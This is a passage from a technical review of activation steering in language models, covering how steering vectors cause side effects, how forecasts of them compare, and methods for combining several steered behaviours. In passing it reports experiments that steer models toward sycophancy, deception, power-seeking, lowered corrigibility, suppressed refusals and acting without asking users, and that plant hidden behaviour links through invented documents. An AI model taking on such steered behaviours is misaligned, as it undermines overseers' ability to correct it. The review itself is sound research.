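| Strength c | Probability of a target token | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.007 |
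| 2 | 6.9% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.39 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.55 |
| 8 | 97% | 3.35 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 5.30 |

Increasing the steering strength from 6 to 8 raises the target tokens' share of the output by 17 percentage points and more than doubles the loss. Going from 8 to 10 adds less than 3 points and increases the loss by another 2 units. Raj's 6.6% rise in perplexity corresponds to a loss of 0.064, which the example reaches when target tokens go from 1% to about 9% of the output. A rise of that size could therefore come entirely from steering that works as intended. The drop in mathematics scores is harder to explain this way, since there is no obvious reason why making a model more sycophantic or short-sighted would make it worse at arithmetic.

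Tests on eleven language models of up to 8 billion parameters, with twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine, mostly agree with the theory. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength. The target concept's frequency usually followed an S-curve, with some dips. In some cases, punctuation displaced the concept at intermediate strengths. In another case, the model that judged the outputs counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, so the concept's frequency falsely appeared to rise early.

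### Comparison with proportional disturbance

The interference calculation predicts that each readout moves in proportion to steering strength. None of these experiments tested that directly, since they recorded scores and token probabilities rather than the readouts. Proportional shifts should produce the U-shaped loss in a well-trained model, but any fixed vector that changes the output gives the same curve near zero strength. The curve therefore does not show whether the shifts come from chance overlap, related directions or the target itself.

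Raj's correlations between steering strength and loss can't show whether losses grow in proportion to strength or faster. The correlations are high, between 0.71 and 0.94 within each model for Wikipedia text, but either pattern could produce them. If strengths are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, strength and its square have a correlation of 0.97. Distinguishing the two patterns requires measuring one vector at many strengths.

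Reversing the steering vector is a stricter test, because a proportional shift must change sign with it. Yang and colleagues found that some weak vectors slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's MMLU scores, and that reversing them removed the gains or turned them into losses. This is consistent with a proportional shift in something MMLU performance depends on. Overlap with a related direction seems a more likely cause than chance overlap, because the many small shifts from chance overlap should largely cancel over thousands of questions.

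In free text, steering in either direction increased hallucination. On a judge model's scale from 0 to 4, Raj's models averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with it, whether the vector was meant to increase hallucination or reduce it. One would expect this pattern from squared terms such as added length, or from errors that hurt in either direction. In the multiple-choice version of the same behaviour, both signs had worked as intended.

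Normalisation stops side effects from growing in proportion to steering strength once the strength is high. In the tests reported in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, cross-entropy levelled off once the steering vector dominated the activation.

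## Whether overlap between directions explains the side effects

If overlap causes side effects, the overlap between two steering vectors should predict how steering one behaviour changes the other. Testing this requires steering and measuring many behaviours in the same model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 67 behaviours in three open models.

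### Measuring each behaviour's effect on the others

Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours, ranging from empathy and humour to security precautions in code. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and scaled it to length 1. They then added the vector at every token in one middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B. Steering reliably shifted the intended behaviour for 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 behaviours, respectively. The remaining behaviours stayed in the study as possible side effects.

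They tested each vector on six sets of 16 prompts, such as broken code, angry customers and ambiguous requests, because a behaviour can only change on prompts where it could appear. They sampled four answers per prompt at each of five strengths, from negative to positive, all within the range where the text stayed coherent. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings against steering strength, then averaged the slopes across prompts. The average slope, M_ij, measures the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. The full matrix required about 128,000 answers per model.

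Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. The largest exceeded one point. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering the model to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions and next steps, by 1.09 points.

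A straight line described most of these effects well. Tests for curvature rejected the straight line in 12–23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but adding a curve improved the fit only slightly. This supports the assumption that the disturbance is proportional to steering strength, at least within the coherent range.

The method also rules out normalisation as a major cause of these particular effects. Added length weakens other features by the same amount whether the vector is positive or negative, so it barely affects a slope fitted across both signs. For the same reason, the matrix doesn't capture damage that occurs with both signs, such as the rise in hallucination that Raj observed.

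The ratings have limits. A second judge model largely agreed with the first (rank correlation 0.93 on the answers it rated). But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement reached the preset standard for only four.

### Four possible causes

The earlier interference calculations mostly assumed that unrelated features overlap by chance. Training could also place two directions close together because their features often occur together in text. A model might learn from documents that two behaviours belong to the same character, and then produce both when steering brings out one. Finally, later layers could turn quite different steering vectors into the same response, such as a longer answer.

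These causes can act together, but each would produce a different pattern on its own.

| Cause | Effect of a random vector of equal length | Behaviours that change | Effects of A on B and of B on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance overlap | as large as that of a real vector | no common pattern | equal if readouts match feature directions |
| Correlations in the data | smaller | those that occur together in text | usually the same sign |
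| Associations from documents | small | those that documents link, even through a third behaviour | can differ |
| Merging in later layers | small | the same few, whichever vector is added | can differ |

### Evidence against chance overlap

If chance overlap were the main cause of the side effects, a random vector should disturb untargeted features as much as a meaningful vector of the same length. Ong and colleagues found that random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The median significant side effect of a meaningful vector was about thirty times as large.

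This is direct evidence against chance overlap as the main cause, but the control covered only six combinations and one random seed. It also measured behaviours instead of individual features. A rating probably depends on many features, so small shifts with random signs would partly cancel. The feature readouts may therefore have moved without visibly changing behaviour.

The matrix as a whole provides a stronger test. If the steering vectors and readouts pointed in unrelated random directions, the entries of the matrix would be nearly independent. Ong and colleagues counted its effective dimensions, the number of separate patterns that contribute substantially, as

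$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}$$

where the singular values σ_k measure the strength of each pattern. Five equally strong patterns would give a value of 5. Independent entries would give about 26 for a matrix of 52 steered and 52 measured behaviours, and shuffling the real entries gave 23 to 26. The measured values were only 4.6 to 4.9.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance. It contrasts elaborate answers, which include examples, explanations and suggestions, with short, punchy ones. The strongest pattern in the judge's ratings of unsteered answers explained only 9–10% of the variance, so the main pattern doesn't simply reflect how the judge tends to group behaviours. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the measured effects. But about half of the significant side effects came mainly from other patterns, so a change in elaboration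 can't account for all of them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness. They then repeated the test with a random perpendicular vector added to each steering vector. On 100 prompts, the trait scores with and without the random vector differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Sampling noise alone would produce an average difference of about 0.11 between two independent groups of that size.

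They conclude that behaviour can't identify a unique steering vector, because many different vectors have nearly the same effect. Adding a small vector v changes the model's token scores by approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the later layers respond to small changes. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to this approximation.

The experiment does not show that most directions have no effect on the output, because the random vectors in the trait test had length 1 and a difference of means can be much longer. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors as long as the steering vector, the next-token scores changed 54% to 105% as much as they did with steering. Some of that change may be a uniform shift in all scores, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

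They also report that the perpendicular addition changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did, by a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. Geometry explains much of this difference, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length changes the activation √2 times as much as adding the perpendicular one. The ratio would therefore be about 0.71 even if the later layers responded equally to all directions, and only the Llama ratios are clearly lower than that.

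Random vectors can therefore disturb the output without changing the traits that researchers measure. Chance overlap among many small features could explain that disturbance, but this result makes it a poor explanation for large, repeatable changes in particular behaviours.

### Why cosine similarity predicts so little

Researchers often check for side effects by calculating the cosine between two steering vectors. Ong and colleagues tested this by leaving out one behaviour at a time, fitting a line between cosine and side effect on the rest, and using it to predict the omitted behaviour's effects. The cosine explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best variant of the measure for each model explained 19–23%. In the Gemma models, the best variant used whitening, which rescales the space so that ordinary activations vary equally in every direction.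 Whitening did not help in Qwen, and choosing the best variant for a model required measuring the side effects first.

The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it must predict the same effect whichever vector is used for steering. But among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, making the model more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but making it disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough. Retests on the individual prompts confirmed the opposite signs in 174 of the 182 such pairs that had enough data.

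Overlap can still produce opposite signs if readout directions differ from feature directions. Take the earlier cat direction (1, 0) and happy direction (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. Suppose the model reads "happy" along its own direction but reads "cat" along (1, −1). Adding the cat direction raises the happy reading by 0.6, while adding the happy direction lowers the cat reading by 0.2. Opposite signs therefore rule out the case in which each readout direction equals its feature direction, but not linear interference in general.

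About half of the pairs would have opposite signs if readouts were unrelated to feature directions, and none would if the two were identical. The observed share lies between these values, which suggests that readouts and feature directions are related but far from equal.

Asymmetry only partly explains why the cosine does poorly. The symmetric part of each matrix accounts for about 60% of the total squared effects, although this figure includes each behaviour's effect on itself. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore have explained much more than 23%.

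### Forecasting with readout directions

Ong and colleagues replaced the second steering vector with a readout. Using 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, they trained a linear readout r_j for each behaviour, four or five layers after the steering layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts activations at the later layer from those at the steering layer. The forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j\rangle = \langle W^{\top} r_j, v_i\rangle$$

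The second form is the earlier disturbance formula, c⟨b_j, v⟩, with Wᵀr_j as the readout direction and the common scale omitted. The forecast therefore tests linear interference without assuming that readout directions equal feature directions.

The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for a newly steered behaviour. It includes only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the readouts could reliably detect in unsteered text.

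| Basis of the prediction | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Readout without the map W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Readout with the map W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Readout of the actual later shift | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

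Using readout directions improves the forecast, but it remains far below the limit. Replacing the map with the actual shift from steering helps only in Gemma-3-12B, so errors in the map are not the main problem.

The readouts are a more likely source of error. Ong and colleagues refitted them to the measured side effects of other vectors, then applied them to the actual shift produced by a vector left out of the fit. The correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A linear readout of the later activation can recover much of the pattern of side effects, but the direction that best detects a behaviour in ordinary text is often the wrong one for predicting how steering will change it. This method requires steering the model first, so it can't predict side effects in advance.

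Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine got 66–75% right on its own largest predictions, and the difference was within the margin of error. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

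The size of a side effect depended more on the affected behaviour, which explained 34–49% of the variation, than on the steered behaviour, which explained 5–15%. In the linear formula, this would mean that some behaviours have much longer readout vectors than others. Ranking behaviours by how much other steering vectors had moved them identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did.

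### Directions shaped by the data

Overlap predicts side effects much better for the meanings of single words. Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's input vector along one of their 28 scales by 35% of the vector's length, then restored the vector to its original length. They then asked Gemma 3 models to choose which of two opposite adjectives, such as "kind" or "cruel", they associated more with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, made the model associate it more with kindness.

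In models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the average side effect between two scales rose in proportion to the cosine between them. The most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model had side effects of about 10 percentage points. The pattern was similar but somewhat weaker in Llama and Qwen models. This is the clearest evidence that overlap causes side effects, because the researchers changed the vectors instead of only comparing features that tend to occur together.

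The experiment supports meaningful overlap more than chance overlap, since the cosines closely followed human associations between the scales. It also tests a simpler case than most steering. The question is directly about the scale whose adjectives define the direction, so the feature direction and the readout are probably close. By contrast, a behaviour such as initiative depends on a whole answer, and the model can express it in many ways.

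Prieto and colleagues explain why training might favour such overlaps. When data vary along only as many directions as the model has dimensions, a linear network can arrange its features so that the interference on each is exactly proportional to that feature's own value. Suppose two features always have equal values and share one dimension, each with a direction of length 1/√2. If both have value 1, both readings are correctly 1, with half of each coming from the feature's own direction and half from the other's. This arrangement relies on the correlation between the features, which steering breaks. Adding one unit of the first feature alone raises both readings by a half, so the side effect is as large as the intended effect.

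If correlations in the training text explained behavioural side effects, behaviours that tend to occur together in unsteered answers should also change together under steering. Ong and colleagues built a similarity matrix from the judge's ratings of 1,288 unsteered answers and found that it explained none of the variance in side effects on new behaviours. This result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but the test covered only 26 steered behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, and a model's own answers may not reflect the correlations in its training text.

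Side effects can also cross from one group of related behaviours to another. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for clear policy explanations made advertising copy 0.89 points less punchy. In the theory of Ivanov and colleagues, features can interfere only if they share part of the space, so if each group had its own part, side effects would stay within the group.

### Weighting the disturbance by direction

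Nguyen and colleagues used the geometry of ordinary activations to design a less damaging steering method, called COAST. It keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a chosen cosine γ with the target direction. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it looks for the one with the least damage. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, both scaled to length 1, the problem is

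$$\min_x\ (x-h)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\|=1,\ \ \langle a_{\text{target}},x\rangle=\gamma$$

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of text. It penalizes changes along directions in which ordinary activations are large. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because it accounts for features that occur together without requiring a list of features.

The permitted activations form something like a circle of latitude on a globe with the target at the pole. COAST starts where a direct rotation towards the target would reach that latitude. It then repeatedly finds the direction in which damage falls fastest, removes any component that would change the activation's length or latitude, and moves a short distance along the sphere. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this path reaches the best possible point if the steps are infinitely small.

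In Qwen2.5-14B, the damage measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six short tests of knowledge and reasoning. These correlations may only weakly support the weighted geometry, because the data points came from steering at different strengths. Stronger steering increases the damage measure and lowers accuracy, so the unweighted length of the change might correlate with accuracy nearly as well. A better test would keep that length fixed and vary only the direction of the change.

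The comparison with direct rotation comes closer to such a test because both methods preserve the activation's length. Across four models, COAST's accuracy, averaged over steering strengths, ranged from 0.25 percentage points below direct rotation's to 0.33 points above it. The six tests contain only 600 questions in total, so 0.33 points is about two questions.

Weighting the disturbance in this way made almost no difference to accuracy. Direct rotation may already be close to the least damaging choice, or Σ may give weight to the wrong directions. Σ measures where activations are large, which may not be where changes do the most damage, because damage depends on how later layers respond. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that overly large optimisation steps may explain why rotation sometimes did slightly better.

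### Associations learned from documents

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created side effects by teaching a model about fictional characters. One character loved owls and acacia trees. Another explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. A third was an alien who studied quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. For each character, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. The model showed neither preference nor hostility after this training alone.

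They then steered the model towards the harmless behaviour, such as a preference for owls. With the best combination of layer and steering strength, the other behaviour appeared in up to 60% of answers for the owl character, 70% for the duck and 90% for the alien. The same procedure never produced the other behaviour in a model that had not seen the documents.

To test whether the two steering vectors overlapped, Hahm and colleagues removed the second behaviour's direction from the first vector. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 60% and 80% of answers in the three cases. These are the highest rates from a search over many settings, with only ten questions per behaviour, so small rises and falls mean little, but the effect clearly persisted after the removal.

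This rules out overlap between the two steering vectors as a complete explanation, but the first vector may still overlap with the second behaviour's readout, which can point in a different direction from that behaviour's steering vector. In the cat and happy example, removing the happy direction from the cat vector leaves (0.64, −0.48). A readout of "happy" along (0, 1.25) stays the same when the operator adds the original cat vector but falls by 0.6 when the operator adds the corrected one. Removing an overlap between feature directions can therefore create new interference.

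The two behaviours are also associated when no vector is added. When a system prompt specified only the harmless behaviour, the other behaviour appeared in 45–56% of the trained model's answers. The same prompts had no such effect without the document training. A likely explanation is that a prompt describing part of a character the model has learned about leads it to produce the rest.

These associations can also arise through a shared behaviour. The researchers added documents about another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document linked that style to whisky. A search for pairs of behaviours that occur together in the training data would miss this connection.

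The experiment shows that learned associations can cause side effects, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary side effects they explain. A thousand documents about one invented character are unusually concentrated training data, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the varied text of normal pre-training creates similar associations.

### Different vectors with the same effect

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* tested five vectors in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, targeting autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The vectors were almost perpendicular (the largest cosine between any two was 0.086) but had similar effects. In 50 scenarios, the model could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help, and without steering it mostly asked for help.

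All five vectors made the model less likely to ask, including the deference vector, which should have made it ask more often. The autonomy vector increased the number of other tool calls by 1.00 standard deviations, the deference vector by 0.75 and the tool-use vector by 0.62. An overlap of at most 0.086 seems far too small to explain such similar effects.

The results for persistence and risk calibration are weaker evidence of a shared disposition. Both vectors appeared to raise autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but the measure counted any run without a request for help as autonomous, including runs in which the model did nothing. With the risk vector at its reported setting, the model made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% before steering. The study also reports no comparison with random vectors of similar size, which might have disrupted requests for help just as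 much.

Most of the cosines compare vectors from different layers, where the same direction may not mean the same thing. The tool-use and risk vectors come from the same layer, and their cosine is −0.065. The vectors tended to make the model act without asking, but the mix of tools it used differed. Web searches made up 88% of calls with the tool-use vector, while the autonomy vector produced roughly equal numbers of searches and code runs.

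Later layers might create this shared response by reacting strongly to a few directions. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied how sensitive three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were to changes in a steering vector. They measured the loss as the negative log-probability of a suitable first word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and estimated its second derivatives with respect to the vector. The main part of the resulting matrix is

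$$H \approx c^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top} C J\big]$$

where J again gives the response of the token scores to a small change in the activation, and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to those scores. If the loss were equally sensitive in every direction, all eigenvalues of H would be equal. Instead, the largest was 50 to 1,279 times the smallest for sentiment and 71 to 3,727 times for sycophancy, depending on the model and layer.

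The 15 most sensitive directions accounted for only 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length, though that is about 3 to 14 times the share expected from a random vector in 4,096 dimensions. When Azizi and colleagues steered with this component alone, the opposing word was more likely than the target on 60–88% of inputs for sentiment and 53–100% for sycophancy. They describe this as reversed steering, but their measure compares the two words only under steering, so it can include inputs on which the opposing word was already more likely without steering.

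If a model is more sensitive to some directions than others, nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects. Suppose two vectors each have 1% of their squared length along the same sensitive direction and are otherwise perpendicular. That component is 10% of each vector's length, so the cosine between them is 0.01. If H's eigenvalue is 1,000 times larger in that direction than in the others, the response per unit of length is about 32 times stronger. The shared component then has roughly three times the effect of the rest of each vector. This example, constructed for this report, assumes that the curvature comes entirely from the term above.

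On this account, the vectors do overlap, but ordinary cosine similarity doesn't account for the importance of the direction they share. Ong and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea by passing pairs of steering vectors through their linear map before comparing them. This raised the variance explained from 6% to as much as 15% in Gemma-3-4B and from 1% to 7% in Gemma-3-12B, but did not improve the result in Qwen. If later layers merge the effects of different vectors into one response, most of the merging must happen later in the network or in ways that a linear map can't capture.

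## Measured results of steering several behaviours at once

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) built vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and political sycophancy. Used alone, four of the vectors worked, but the sycophancy vector did almost nothing. The researchers then merged all five into a single vector at layer 15, trying both the sum and the mean, with equal weights and with the best individual strengths.

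Merging the vectors mostly failed, and only short-sightedness still shifted substantially in the intended direction. Opposition to immigration tended to move the wrong way, and some merged vectors made the model give nearly the same answer to every question. Adding each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking then shifted about as much as when steered individually, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration showed smaller, less reliable shifts. At multipliers of 1 and −1, next-token accuracy on general text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

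Overlap between directions does not easily explain why separate layers helped. A vector added at layer 11 stays in the residual stream, so by layer 15 the stream contains all five vectors, just as it does with a merged vector. Later layers should then receive much the same interference. One difference is that the researchers added each vector at the layer it came from, and the model may represent a behaviour differently at layer 11 than at layer 15. The comparison also favoured separate layers, because the researchers tried 81 multipliers there but only eight merged vectors.

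### Choosing a layer and strength for each vector

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, suspected that plain addition had failed because of badly chosen layers and strengths. They steered four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to answer English questions briefly and in another language. They first tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best early in the network (layer 6 in the smallest model), and conciseness steering worked best nearer the middle (layer 14). Language steering almost always failed at the latest layer tested.

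They then added both vectors at these settings. The score was the harmonic mean of how often the answer was in the right language, how much shorter it was, and how relevant it was, so a low value on any one measure lowers the whole score. The combination could produce short answers in the target language, but its average score was generally lower than that of a prompt asking for the same thing. Results also varied widely between languages.

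Kang and colleagues' claim that adding vectors works rests more on results with a third vector, which suppresses refusals. Combining it with the language vector beat prompting in all four models, as did combining all three vectors. In the three-way test, however, the prompted models often refused, which made them easier to beat. That test also added the conciseness and refusal vectors at the same layer, so separate layers are not essential.

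All three kinds of vector were close to perpendicular to each other, although language and conciseness had a slight positive cosine in late layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap made the pair harder to combine. Three pairs are too few to establish such a pattern, and nearly perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects, like the five that all made a Qwen model act without asking. Results may have varied between languages simply because some languages need more tokens for the same content, which makes their answers look longer. That would affect prompted answers too, so it can't explain why steering scored lower than prompting.

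### Tones and personality traits

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, varied the number of behaviours steered at once, so their experiment is the most useful for testing a limit. They used three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, five tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) and five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). In each model they tested every combination of one, two or three tones, and did the same for traits. For plain addition, they gave each combination the largest strength that kept the text coherent.

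Some of the tone vectors overlapped far more than chance would produce. At layer 14 of the smallest model, the cosine was −0.45 between concise and expert and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. The trait vectors also differed in length, with the longest 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. If two perpendicular vectors differ in length by a factor of 2.8, their sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer one and 0.34 with the shorter one. Rescaling the vectors to equal length would remove this imbalance, but vectors with a negative cosine would still partly cancel.

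The table shows the average gain per targeted behaviour over the unsteered model, calculated here from the published scores. A language model assigned these scores on a scale from 0 to 10. ORBIT and K-Steering are two of the proposed remedies.

| Method | One behaviour | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, tones | 2.22 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| ORBIT, tones | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| K-Steering, tones | 0.36 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
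| Plain addition, traits | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| ORBIT, traits | 2.09 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| K-Steering, traits | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

With plain addition, the share of targeted tones that improved in an answer fell from 95% for one tone to 51% for two and 38% for three. That is about 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 improved tones per answer, so adding a second or third vector hardly increased the number of tones that improved.

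Interference may not explain the whole decline. A concise answer has less room for the references and nuance that the judge looks for in an expert one, so concise and expert tones conflict regardless of how the model represents them. The scores also seem to depend on how many targets the judge rates. Unsteered answers from Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.86 for tone when the judge rated one target and 5.16 when it rated three, although every tone appeared equally often in both cases. The higher starting score with three targets leaves less room for steering to improve it.

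Other work on personality found that adding vectors at a single layer can succeed. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors together raised extraversion and agreeableness. Adding "outgoing" and subtracting "compassionate" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

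This pair is favourable because the unsteered model already scored 91 out of 100 for compassion. Feng and colleagues also found almost no change in MMLU scores, but their system chooses its own steering strengths and set them close to zero on those questions. The result therefore gives little information about side effects.

Steering vectors for five personality traits may not control all five independently. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) found that three perpendicular directions accounted for 93–96% of the variation among the Big Five vectors in four models. For five perpendicular vectors of equal length, the figure would be 60%, or 75% if the analysis first subtracted their average. If the vectors lay entirely in three dimensions, an operator could set only three of the five traits independently, however wide the model was. The reported experiments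 steer one trait at a time, so they do not test this limit.

### Making the vectors perpendicular

If overlap between steering vectors causes the trouble, making them perpendicular should help. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, do this by changing coordinates. With the steering vectors as the columns of a matrix U, they write each activation as

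$$x = r + Uz$$

where r is perpendicular to every steering vector and z has one coordinate per trait. They change the coordinates of the traits they want to steer and convert back.

In the earlier cat and happy example, the coordinates of an activation are its inner products with (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Each of these readout directions is orthogonal to the other trait's steering vector, so the method changes how the operator measures the traits but leaves the steering vectors unchanged. By the formula above, adding a fixed amount to one coordinate adds that multiple of the trait's original steering vector to the activation, as ordinary steering does.

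The change of coordinates matters when the operator sets each trait to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. Ogasawara and colleagues call this parameterised steering. For a unit vector u and a target value t, it changes the activation to

$$x + (t - \langle u, x\rangle)\,u$$

If two vectors overlap, setting the second trait also moves the first away from its target. In the new coordinates, the operator can set both traits at once or in either order.

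The main tests, on Llama 2 7B Chat, used pairs of traits with cosines from 0.03 to 0.87. For each pair, the researchers steered one trait and measured how much its score varied as they changed the strength of the other. The table gives the standard deviation of that score, averaged over the five pairs with cosines of at least 0.62.

| Method | Variation caused by the other trait |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 |
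| Setting values, measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Setting values, measured trait last | 0.36 |
| Setting values in perpendicular coordinates | 0.83 |

Perpendicular coordinates removed the dependence on order but did not reduce the variation overall, which was 0.83 with them and averaged 0.67 across the two orders without them. Most of the improvement over plain addition came from setting values. This improvement also appeared for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.03, too small an overlap to explain it. With or without perpendicular coordinates, the variation fell from 0.57 to 0.22 for wealth-seeking and from 0.32 to 0.10 for short-sightedness.

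In some cases perpendicular coordinates weakened the steering itself. When the researchers lowered a tendency to coordinate with other AIs, the power-seeking score covered a range of 4.65 with values set directly and 3.27 in perpendicular coordinates. When they lowered corrigibility (acceptance of correction) instead, the power-seeking range shrank from 4.20 to 2.29. But the range for the tendency to coordinate grew from 0.96 to 1.97 when they lowered power-seeking.

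The researchers also steered truthfulness, bias and toxicity together in Llama 3.1 8B. On all three tests, the share of preferred answers was lower with perpendicular coordinates, but still higher than without steering.

| Method | Truthfulness | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.0% | 59.5% | 89.0% |
| Plain addition | 54.0% | 59.0% | 81.0% |
| Setting values | 84.0% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
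| Setting values in perpendicular coordinates | 78.5% | 69.5% | 95.0% |

A likely reason is that overlap sometimes helps. Suppose two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.87 and the model reads each trait along its own vector. Adding both at strength 1 raises each reading by 1.87, with 1 coming from the trait's own vector and 0.87 from the other. Adding one and subtracting the other moves each reading by only 0.13. Removing the overlap therefore makes it easier to separate related traits, but takes away the reinforcement when both should move the same way.

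Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate. Lowering sycophancy from 85% to 46% also reduced warmth from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding a warmth vector raised warmth to 30%, and the perpendicular version raised it to 42%, both still well below the unsteered level. Sycophancy was 51.5% in both cases. The change of coordinates leaves plain addition unchanged, so the extra 12 points probably came from a difference in steering strengths. Ogasawara and colleagues found that their data contained few examples that were warm without being sycophantic, so the vectors may not have captured the distinction between the two.

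### Training vectors in sequence

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) train each new steering vector to work alongside the earlier ones. Each vector is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates texts high in a trait from texts low in it. The first classifier trains on ordinary activations, and the second trains on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations shifted by random multiples of the first vector.

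Adding av₁, where v₁ is the first vector and a is a random scalar, changes the score of a classifier with weights w₂ by a⟨w₂, v₁⟩. Because a is random, this change is noise, and a smaller inner product reduces the classifier's errors. Training therefore pushes the second vector towards a right angle with the first. The same happens for later traits.

Hoppe and colleagues used the method to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. The trait scores run from 1 to 5.

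| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Training the vectors in sequence changed traits much more and damaged fluency much less than training them separately. The cosines between vectors also fell, as expected if overlap had been a problem. But the later classifiers also learned from activations like those they would meet during steering, which may have helped regardless of the cosines. Making the separately trained vectors perpendicular without retraining them would distinguish between the two explanations.

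Separately trained vectors may also be an unusually weak baseline. A classifier's weight vector is a direction for reading a feature, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for reading were not the best for steering.

Steering at random layers raised perplexity by about as much as the full method, but hardly moved the traits in the intended directions. Expressing the new personality therefore does not fully explain the loss of fluency. Multiple-choice tests missed most of the damage. With separately trained vectors, perplexity nearly tripled, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell only from 64% to 62%.

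### Rotating within a shared subspace

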